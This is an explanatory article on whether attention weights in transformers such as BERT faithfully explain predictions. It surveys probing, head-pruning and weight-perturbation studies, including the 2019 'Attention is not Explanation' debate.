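# Attention weights as evidence of how transformers work: their limits, what probing studies established, and the case for diagnostic tests

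## What is an attention weight, and why was it read as an explanation?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a transformer computes while it processes text. It sets how much the model draws on one word when it updates its internal representation of another. The transformer is the neural network design behind BERT, the GPT series and most later language models. One pass over a paragraph can produce millions of these weights. Because each weight connects one word to another, many researchers read the weights as an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. Others disputed that reading from 2019 on, and the dispute widened to what counts as evidence of how a language model works.

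*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Earlier systems had already used attention, mostly in combination with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word after another. The transformer uses attention without recurrence, so it can process all the words of a sentence at once.

### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since without it the model could not use word order.

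The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 12 layers, and each hidden state consists of 768 unlabeled numbers.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second learned matrix. In the original design, with learned constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, that is

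$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

A residual connection around each part adds the part's output to its input, and a normalisation step then rescales the sum. A position's own vector therefore carries forward through the stack whatever the attention part does, and attention only adds to it.

### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three matrices to get three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of position $i$ with the keys to find the positions relevant to $i$. The values contain the information that the other positions pass on to $i$.

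To compare position $i$ with position $j$, the head takes the dot product of query $q_i$ and key $k_j$: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It divides this by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The result is a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. (The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "logits" for these scores.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for position $i$ is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

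$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

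Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for some position. The softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a total of 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is then $0.67\,v_1 + 0.24\,v_2 + 0.09\,v_3$.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A weight is therefore relative, and it can fall just because another token's score rose. The weights for a position always sum to one, so a head must distribute all its weight even when no other token is relevant to that position.

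The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. In the original transformer $d_k$ was 64, so the divisor was 8, and the scores 2, 1 and 0 would come from dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, the first token would get a weight above 0.999, and the other two would have less than 0.001 between them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when the weights are this extreme, the gradients, the signals that tell the training procedure how to adjust the matrices, become too small to be useful.

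Finally, the layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. A layer has several heads because a single head has to average everything it draws on into one vector. In translation tests, a model with one head per layer scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Quality also dropped with too many heads.

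One head's attention weights on one input form a square table called the attention map. It has a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps per input, or about 2.4 million weights for an input of 128 tokens.

### BERT and GPT-style models

Much of the early research on attention weights in transformers used BERT, which Google released in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the model predict the originals. (They replaced one in ten of the chosen tokens with a random token and left another one in ten unchanged, because the blank marker never appears when the model is in use.) A blank can have useful context on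 both sides, so every position in BERT can draw on every other, earlier or later.

BERT also uses two special tokens that are not words. CLS, for "classification", stands at the start of every input, and its final hidden state represents the whole input when the task is to classify texts. SEP, for "separator", marks the end of a stretch of text. A second training task relied on both tokens. The model received two passages and had to predict, from the hidden state of CLS, whether the second followed the first in the source document. CLS and SEP have queries, keys and values like any other token, and they receive a share of the attention. After this pre-training, users typically fine-tune BERT, training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

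GPT-style models learn to predict the next token. A position must not draw on later tokens, because the model could then copy the answer. The model blocks later tokens by setting their raw scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. If the third token in the example above came after the current position, the scores would be 2, 1 and $-\infty$, and the weights would be 0.73, 0.27 and 0. This is why about half the weights in a GPT-style model's attention map are zero.

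Devlin and colleagues argued that the one-sided restriction hurts performance on tasks such as question answering, and their results at the time supported this. BERT-base, built to match the first GPT in size, averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while GPT averaged 75.1. But next-token prediction is the natural way to generate text, and the chat models that followed are GPT-style, so a finding about BERT's attention heads may not hold for them.

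### Why the weights looked like an explanation

Attention weights are easier to read than anything else inside a transformer. Each weight refers to a pair of words, whereas nobody can tell what the 768 numbers of a hidden state represent by looking at them. The weights for each position sum to one, so they look like shares, such as 67% from one word and 24% from another. They are also easy to draw as lines between two side-by-side copies of the sentence, with darker lines for larger weights.

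Vaswani and colleagues already made such drawings. They suggested that "as side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and gave examples in an appendix from the fifth of their encoder's six layers. In one, several heads connect the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. In another, two heads focus their weights sharply on a few words when processing "its", and Vaswani and colleagues describe these heads as "apparently involved" in working out what the pronoun refers to.

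Attention weights became trivial to access soon after. In 2019, Hugging Face published *Name change*, the release notes for version 1.0 of its library of transformer models. According to the notes, every model in the library could now return all its attention weights and hidden states if the user switched on one option for each.

The best-known justification for reading the weights comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which covers all 144 heads of BERT-base. Clark and colleagues wrote that attention is naturally interpretable because "an attention weight has a clear meaning", which is how much a particular word counts when the model computes the next representation of the current word. BERT splits some words into several tokens, so to get weights between whole words, they added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming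 from them. The weights from each word still sum to one.

In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) attribute attention's popularity as an explanation to this idea, which they note was under debate. They also warn that the drawings in many papers show hand-picked examples and are not definitive evidence.

What Clark and colleagues wrote correctly describes the arithmetic. Within one head, $\alpha_{ij}$ is exactly the factor by which the head multiplies $v_j$. But someone who asks why a model called a film review negative is asking about the output, which also depends on the other heads, the feed-forward blocks, the residual connections and all the later layers. The weight alone also doesn't show how large the value vector was. Going from "this head gave the word 'dull' a weight of 0.67" to "the model called the review negative because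 of 'dull'" therefore requires a further assumption. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that early work relied on this assumption but rarely stated it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is standardly called plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and criticize many researchers for conflating the two.

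Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions because they learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' success nor their approval can establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. If people could tell this by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

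Attention maps are open to this confusion. A line from a pronoun to its noun looks right because a human reader would connect the same two words, but that shows only that the map is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some researchers had considered attention "inherently interpretable", and they answer that this claim has to be verified like any other. If a map marks some words as important, one can test it by checking that the output changes when the highest-ranked words are erased and stays the same when the lowest-ranked are. Because every explanation simplifies, none would meet a strict standard of faithfulness, so they would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

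*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses the terms faithfulness and plausibility to evaluate explanations, and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach their goals. It also still includes attention weights among the ways to score the importance of input tokens, along with methods that delete tokens or compute gradients.

### BERTology and its other tools

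Besides drawing attention, researchers have studied these models with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the text, such as each word's part of speech, from another model's hidden states. In the lecture *Understanding Representations from Pre-trained Language Models*, Vu (2019) stressed the method's main rule, which is to train only the probe and leave the model under study unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the property in a form that the probe can extract.

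An intervention is a change that researchers make inside a running model to see whether its output changes. The simplest kind, an ablation, removes a component or replaces it with a constant, for instance by setting one attention head's output to zero. Kadem and Zheng consider interventions decisively different from drawings and correlations, because a pattern may accompany a behaviour without producing it.

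A diagnostic benchmark is a test set built so that a model's right and wrong answers show whether it has one particular ability, without examining the model's internals. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, assembled an early suite of these tests from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. Many such tests use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" differ only in the verb. If a model reliably prefers the first, that is some evidence that it can match a verb to its subject even with another noun in between.

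By 2019, research into the inner workings of BERT and similar models was being called BERTology. In its release notes that year, Hugging Face promised a script called run_bertology.py, and Vu's lecture at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on 14 November had a section titled BERTology. Vu sent students to Hugging Face's documentation. A later copy of that page, *BERTology*, describes a growing field "that some call" by the name, which suggests that the company picked the word up from others. Rogers and colleagues then used it in the title of their survey. In The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Rogers recalled that the survey's first version, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were over a hundred. The final version cites about 150 because the survey reached the journal's page limit in August.

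## What did researchers find when they inspected and removed attention heads?

Researchers studied BERT's attention heads in two main ways. Some studies compared attention maps with linguists' annotations, such as grammatical relations, and found some heads with recognizable roles. Others removed heads and measured how much worse the model became. They found that models can lose many of their heads and perform almost as well, but they disagreed about whether the heads with recognizable roles are the ones that matter.

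### Heads that track grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues first ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Many of its 144 heads followed simple patterns. Four heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same with the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their weight widely, typically giving no single word more than a tenth of it.

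Clark and colleagues then tested whether attention heads track grammar. In a dependency analysis, every word in a sentence except the main one depends on exactly one other word, its parent. (Linguists usually call the parent the "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) In "She reads old books", "books" depends on "reads" as its direct object, and "old" depends on "books". To use each attention head as a ready-made parser, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as each word's predicted parent. They then compared these predictions with the annotations in a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Because related words are often close together, they also scored a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two words to the left.

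No head was good at grammar in general. The best one was right for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. But several heads were very good at a particular relation. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. As a control, they also tested a BERT-large with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent. The BERT-base figures come from Clark and colleagues, and the rest come from Htut and colleagues, who used different texts and accepted a link in either direction.

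| Relation | Best head, BERT-base | Fixed-distance rule | Best head, BERT-large | Fixed-distance rule | Best head, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

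The last column makes it unlikely that the good scores came from luck in picking the best of several hundred heads for each relation. The fixed-distance rule is a harder test. For determiners and direct objects, the best heads beat it by about 40 points or more. For adjectives they beat it by only five to seven points, so a head that simply attended to the next word would do almost as well.

Clark and colleagues also found a head in the fifth layer that does fairly well at coreference, which means linking an expression to an earlier mention of the same thing. The head put its largest weight on a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases. Picking the nearest mention with the same main word was correct in 52% of cases, and a simple rule-based system was correct in 69%.

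"What Does BERT Look At?" examines what BERT has learned and explicitly does not try to explain its predictions. The paper treats a head that tracks direct objects as an important finding even if the model doesn't always use that head for a given task. The head's 86.8% accuracy therefore shows only that a reader can find the relation in the attention map.

### Whole sentences and agreement

Since different heads specialize in different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on all 144 maps together. They measured it by its unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a parser picks the right parent, whatever the type of relation. The simplest version gives each head $k$ two learned numbers, $w_k$ and $u_k$, one for each direction of attention:

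$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right).$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, and $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ puts on $j$ when it updates $i$. This version reached 61 UAS, meaning it found the right parent for 61 words in 100. In a second version, the two numbers depended on the words, through pretrained GloVe word vectors, so the classifier could rely mostly on the determiner head when the word was "the". This version reached 77 UAS.

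Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the maps represent English syntax fairly thoroughly. Attention accounts for only part of the score, since a small network given the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention maps, scored 58. The original classifier scored only 30 when the maps came from a BERT with mostly random weights. The trained maps therefore add a lot, but a classifier trained on annotated sentences had to combine the information in them.

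Htut and colleagues did not use such a classifier. They took one head's map at a time and computed its maximum spanning tree, which is the tree that connects every word and has the largest total weight. They also supplied the root word. The trees were usually better than a trivial analysis that attaches each word to its neighbour, but not by much, even though the trivial analysis was not given the root. Fine-tuning BERT on a grammar task made little difference. Htut and colleagues concluded that some heads specialize in single relations, that no head parses whole sentences, and that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax that other researchers had found in BERT's hidden states.

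The two results are compatible, because one study used training to combine 144 heads and the other examined heads one at a time. Rogers and colleagues raise a different objection to the negative result, which is that Htut and colleagues, like many others, left the CLS and SEP tokens out of the attention maps. If CLS holds some of the information about sentence structure, the weights between ordinary words would not show the full tree.

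Subject-verb agreement is a narrower test, since only one noun in the sentence is the right one. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, generated 10,000 sentences of each of several types, such as "the cat near the dog does sleep". The verb agrees with "cat", and "dog" is a distractor. In each layer of BERT-base they averaged over the 12 heads to get the weight $a$ that the verb puts on each noun, and computed a confusion score:

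$$\text{confusion} = -\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the subject gets all the weight and 1 if the two nouns get equal shares. The averages for the four sentence types ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Even 0.81 corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43 in favour of the subject. The scores still varied with grammar, and were lower when the distractor was inside a relative clause ("the cat that can comfort the dog"), which also causes people less trouble, and when the distractor differed from the subject in number.

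However, the averaging may hide differences between heads. Suppose one of the 12 heads chose the subject every time while the other 11 split their weight evenly between the two nouns. If every head gave the two nouns the same combined weight, the subject's share would be 6.5 out of 12 and the confusion score would be about 0.88. That is in the middle of the range Lin and colleagues reported, so their figures cannot rule out a specialist head for agreement. *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (2020) scored heads individually and found that, in every language it covered, some heads linked agreeing words to a statistically significant degree.

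### What most of the maps look like

Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token SEP, which is not a word. SEP appeared twice in each passage, and most passages were 128 tokens long, so an even spread would give the two SEP tokens about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP means "do nothing". The head for direct objects fits this explanation. It puts its weight on the verb when it updates an object, but mostly on SEP when it updates a word that isn't a noun. Clark and colleagues also computed gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a weight would change the model's output. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to SEP were very small. Another possible explanation is that SEP collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use. SEP should then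 draw on many words, but heads that update SEP put over 90% of their weight on the two SEP tokens. Later researchers found that heads in other models also put unneeded weight on certain tokens, now called attention sinks.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT-base's maps by their overall look. They described five patterns:

- vertical stripes, where nearly every token puts its weight on CLS or SEP;
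- diagonals, where tokens put their weight on the previous or next token;
- a mix of stripes and diagonals;
- blocks, where tokens put their weight on their own sentence when the input has two;
- a heterogeneous rest, which varies with the input.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. They reasoned that only the heterogeneous maps were likely to reflect linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. The share of these maps ranged from 32% for MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, to 61% for QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions are duplicates. They stress that these figures are upper limits, since a heterogeneous map does not necessarily reflect such structure.

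The limits may not be strict, though. The direct-object head puts most words' weight on SEP, so its map could easily be mistaken for a vertical stripe. The map of a determiner head that usually attends to the next word would look like a diagonal. The shape of a map is therefore a crude guide to what a head does, which matters for a later pruning study that relied on the same five categories.

### Removing heads one by one and together

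Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of individual heads to zero in two trained models, without training them further. One model translated English into French. The other was BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads. The translations improved in half of those cases. Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This caused no significant loss in any of BERT's 12 layers and little in most layers of the translation model. The one large loss came in the decoder, which writes the translation and has separate heads for attending to the source sentence. When only one of these heads was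 left in the last layer, the model lost more than 13 of its 36 BLEU points.

To remove heads from the whole model at once, they needed a quick estimate of each head's importance. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a number $\xi_h$, normally 1, and calculated how sensitive the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ was to that number, averaged over examples $x$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

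When Michel and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest scores first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm. After that, performance fell sharply. They could therefore remove most heads individually, but not most of them together. If two heads supply the same information, a model can work without either one but fail without both. Each head would then look redundant when tested alone, even though both were supplying information the model needed.

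Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads without removing them, by giving every token in an input of length $L$ the same attention weight, $1/L$. On every task they tried, disabling some heads improved the results. The best gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on one task to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, a task about whether one text follows from another. These gains deserve some caution because they are the best results from many trials, and the two largest came from the two smallest data sets, where chance matters most. On two of the largest data sets, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

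Kovaleva and colleagues learned more by combining inspection, which suggested what a head contributes, with disabling, which tested whether the model depended on it. Two heads put unusually large weights on links between words with connected roles in a situation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, so the fine-tuned models apparently did not depend on either one. Disabling two other heads did hurt performance, both on RTE and on a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. These heads' attention maps had large weights on words that occurred in both sentences, which suggests that the model compared the sentences word by word.

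### Do the interpretable heads survive?

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 encoder heads and found three kinds of specialised head among the important heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads identified a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away. One head in the first layer gave more weight to the rarest words in the sentence.

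They then pruned the encoder while continuing to train it. A gate $g_i$ multiplied the output of each head, and the training objective included a penalty for open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right).$$

The first term measures translation errors, and the sum is the expected number of heads still in use. A larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. The gates are random during training but end up almost fully open or closed. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in an English-Russian model, which lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 points. In a model trained on film subtitles, they removed 44 heads and the score fell by 0.25. When 17 heads were left, every role they had identified was still present, and they concluded that the specialized heads are the most important.

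These numbers are far higher than the 20% in Michel and colleagues' translation model. The models differ, but much of the difference is probably due to the extra training, which let the rest of the encoder adapt to each removal. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The result therefore shows that a translation model can work with few heads, but not that the original model used only those few. Models trained from scratch with the reduced set of heads also translated worse than the pruned ones, so heads that a trained model doesn't need may still have helped it learn.

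Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did not find the same pattern in BERT. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each of the nine GLUE tasks five times, with different random starting values for the output layer. They then removed heads and feed-forward blocks, starting with those with the lowest importance scores, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. If BERT relied on particular linguistic heads to solve a task, those heads should have survived in all five runs.

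The five runs mostly did not keep the same heads. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the surviving heads. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs could decide which ones stayed. Using Kovaleva and colleagues' categories, Prasanna and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.015) between surviving all five runs and having a heterogeneous attention map. Taking the size of the vectors into account raised the correlation only to 0.025.

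Researchers have proposed three explanations for why the surviving heads were not the interpretable ones. Prasanna and colleagues suspected that the GLUE tasks may be easy enough to solve without much linguistic knowledge. In The Gradient, Rogers added that most components may be redundant, or that the importance scores may be too insensitive to detect real differences between them.

Voita and colleagues counted positional heads among the important specialists. Prasanna and colleagues classed the same kind of attention map, a diagonal, as linguistically trivial, but they too found it in many of the important heads. The two studies do conflict on syntactic heads, which lasted longest in translation but had no clear advantage in BERT, although the studies used different models, tasks and pruning methods.

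Prasanna and colleagues also built "bad" subnetworks, mainly from components that pruning had removed, then restored their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again. These averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as a strong recurrent network from before BERT, at 0.68. A BERT with random initial weights, pruned to the same size, averaged 0.52, so the discarded components still held a lot of useful information from pre-training.

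### Replacing attention maps with averages

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much it matters that attention maps change with the input. For each head, they averaged its maps over many texts and used that average for every input. The fifth token, for example, always put the same weight on the third, whatever the two words were. The value vectors came from the actual text, so words still influenced each other's hidden states. The researchers froze the models, trained a small classifier on top, and compared the results with and without the replacement.

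They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks. Replacing every attention map with its average reduced scores by a mean of only 8%. Replacing just the half that seemed to depend least on the input made little difference and sometimes raised scores.

The averaged maps still contain a lot of structure, however. In RoBERTa-base, about 90% of them had a diagonal, so the heads kept passing information between neighbouring tokens. Setting the maps to zero was far more damaging, lowering the score for recognizing names from 0.92 to 0.57, compared with 0.89 for the averages. On these tasks, the models could largely do without the variation from one input to the next, which is what someone reads when they use a map to explain a particular answer.

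This result also has limits. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, RoBERTa-base fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a much larger loss than the average. On MRPC, some of the altered models scored little better than always giving the most common answer, so a small percentage drop can mean that a model lost most of what it had learned. The better models also lost more, and Hassid and colleagues suggest that they may perform better partly because they make better use of attention. Today's much stronger models may not be able to do without input-dependent attention to the same degree.

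### Redundancy and the survey's verdict

Later theoretical work helps to explain how heads can be both specialized and easy to remove. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), a model's capacity on a relation-recognition task depends mainly on the combined length of the key vectors across its heads. Splitting that capacity among several heads keeps different relations from interfering with each other, but heads that are too small are limited in what they can represent. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which about one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, and the rest can be removed without significant loss. With the ordinary softmax, a head that has not found the relevant token must still put its weight on irrelevant ones, which makes its attention map noisy. This may also cause some of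 the patterns that researchers see in real maps.

How much a head matters also depends on what else is in the model. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, 22% of the heads remained. When they pruned feed-forward blocks as well, 49% remained, presumably because the heads had to make up for the missing blocks. A head that can be removed from one version of the model may therefore be necessary in another, so it is hard to conclude that a removable head does nothing.

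In their 2020 survey, Rogers and colleagues concluded that some BERT heads specialize in certain grammatical relations but that no single head contains the whole syntactic tree. Citing Lin and colleagues, they called attention weights weak indicators of agreement. They also cited Kovaleva and colleagues to support the claim that most heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information, at least after fine-tuning on GLUE. They put the share of heterogeneous heads below 50%, although Kovaleva and colleagues had reported up to 61% for one task. They also wrote that the patterns of individual heads cannot give a complete account of a model with many layers.

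The survey called the evidence from pruning inconclusive because the studies of translation models and of BERT used different models and methods. Its main reservation was that pruning experiments assume a piece of knowledge sits in a particular head or layer. If the knowledge is spread across the network, or if another component holds a copy, removing one head reveals little about what that head was doing.

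## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

Changing the attention weights often does not change the prediction much, at least in the models where the dispute began. In 2019, two groups of researchers altered the weights in trained text classifiers and found that most predictions stayed nearly the same. Both concluded that the weights are a poor guide to why a model made a prediction. Critics replied that it makes little sense to alter the weights separately from the rest of the model, and that many of the tasks did not need attention.

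### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. It produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word, which also depends on the surrounding words. One attention layer then gives each word a single weight $\alpha_t$, and the rest of the model receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states:

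$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. This design is far simpler than BERT, which has 144 attention maps per input. It has only one set of attention weights, and the prediction follows directly from them, so attention should have a good chance of explaining the prediction.

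Jain and Wallace trained these models to judge film reviews, sort news articles, recognize diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions about a passage, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

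They used two other measures of importance. The gradient estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the output changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

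The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect the recurrent network lowers the correlation. The hidden state for "was" can contain information about a nearby "waste", so a large weight on it doesn't mean that "was" mattered.

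Weak correlations are not decisive, because nobody knows the true importance of each word. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They also conceded that the many irrelevant words in a text could add noise to $\tau$, although gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than with attention on almost every task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports a more basic objection by Neely and colleagues, that testing one measure by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of measures.

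In their second test, Jain and Wallace left the hidden states as they were, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In many texts one word had a large weight, yet shuffling made little difference. For example, in a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put much of its weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

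They then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative $\tilde{\alpha}$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon .$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. Jain and Wallace limited the TVD between the original and new predictions to $\epsilon$, which they set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. Within that limit, they found weights close to the maximum JSD from the originals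 for many texts. In the film review, an alternative that put its weight on "was" instead of "waste" also gave a prediction of 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model detected the diagnosis in a discharge summary, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis, and the model misses the diagnosis if it puts too little weight on them.

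### Deleting weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which hidden states matter to the final decision. They did not examine how those hidden states relate to the original words. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted review ratings. Some models applied attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and in these they tested only the last attention layer.

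They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In one test, they compared deleting the largest weight with deleting another at random. For models with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, neither deletion changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts. In another 8% to 12%, only deleting the largest weight changed it. The reverse was much rarer. The largest weight is therefore more important than a random one, but it rarely determines the decision alone, even though these models typically weighted ten or fewer sentences.

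This is probably because texts repeat information. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the model can lose any one of them without changing its prediction. Serrano and Smith therefore also deleted weights one after another until the decision changed. Deleting the most important weights first should change the decision after few deletions. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

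Deleting weights in attention order usually changed the decision sooner than deleting them in random order. But in every model with an encoder, gradient order changed the decision sooner than attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to delete almost all of the weights, whichever order they used. With an encoder that combined only neighbouring words, the decision changed much sooner. With no encoder, attention order worked about as well as gradient order, or better. These differences between encoders support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

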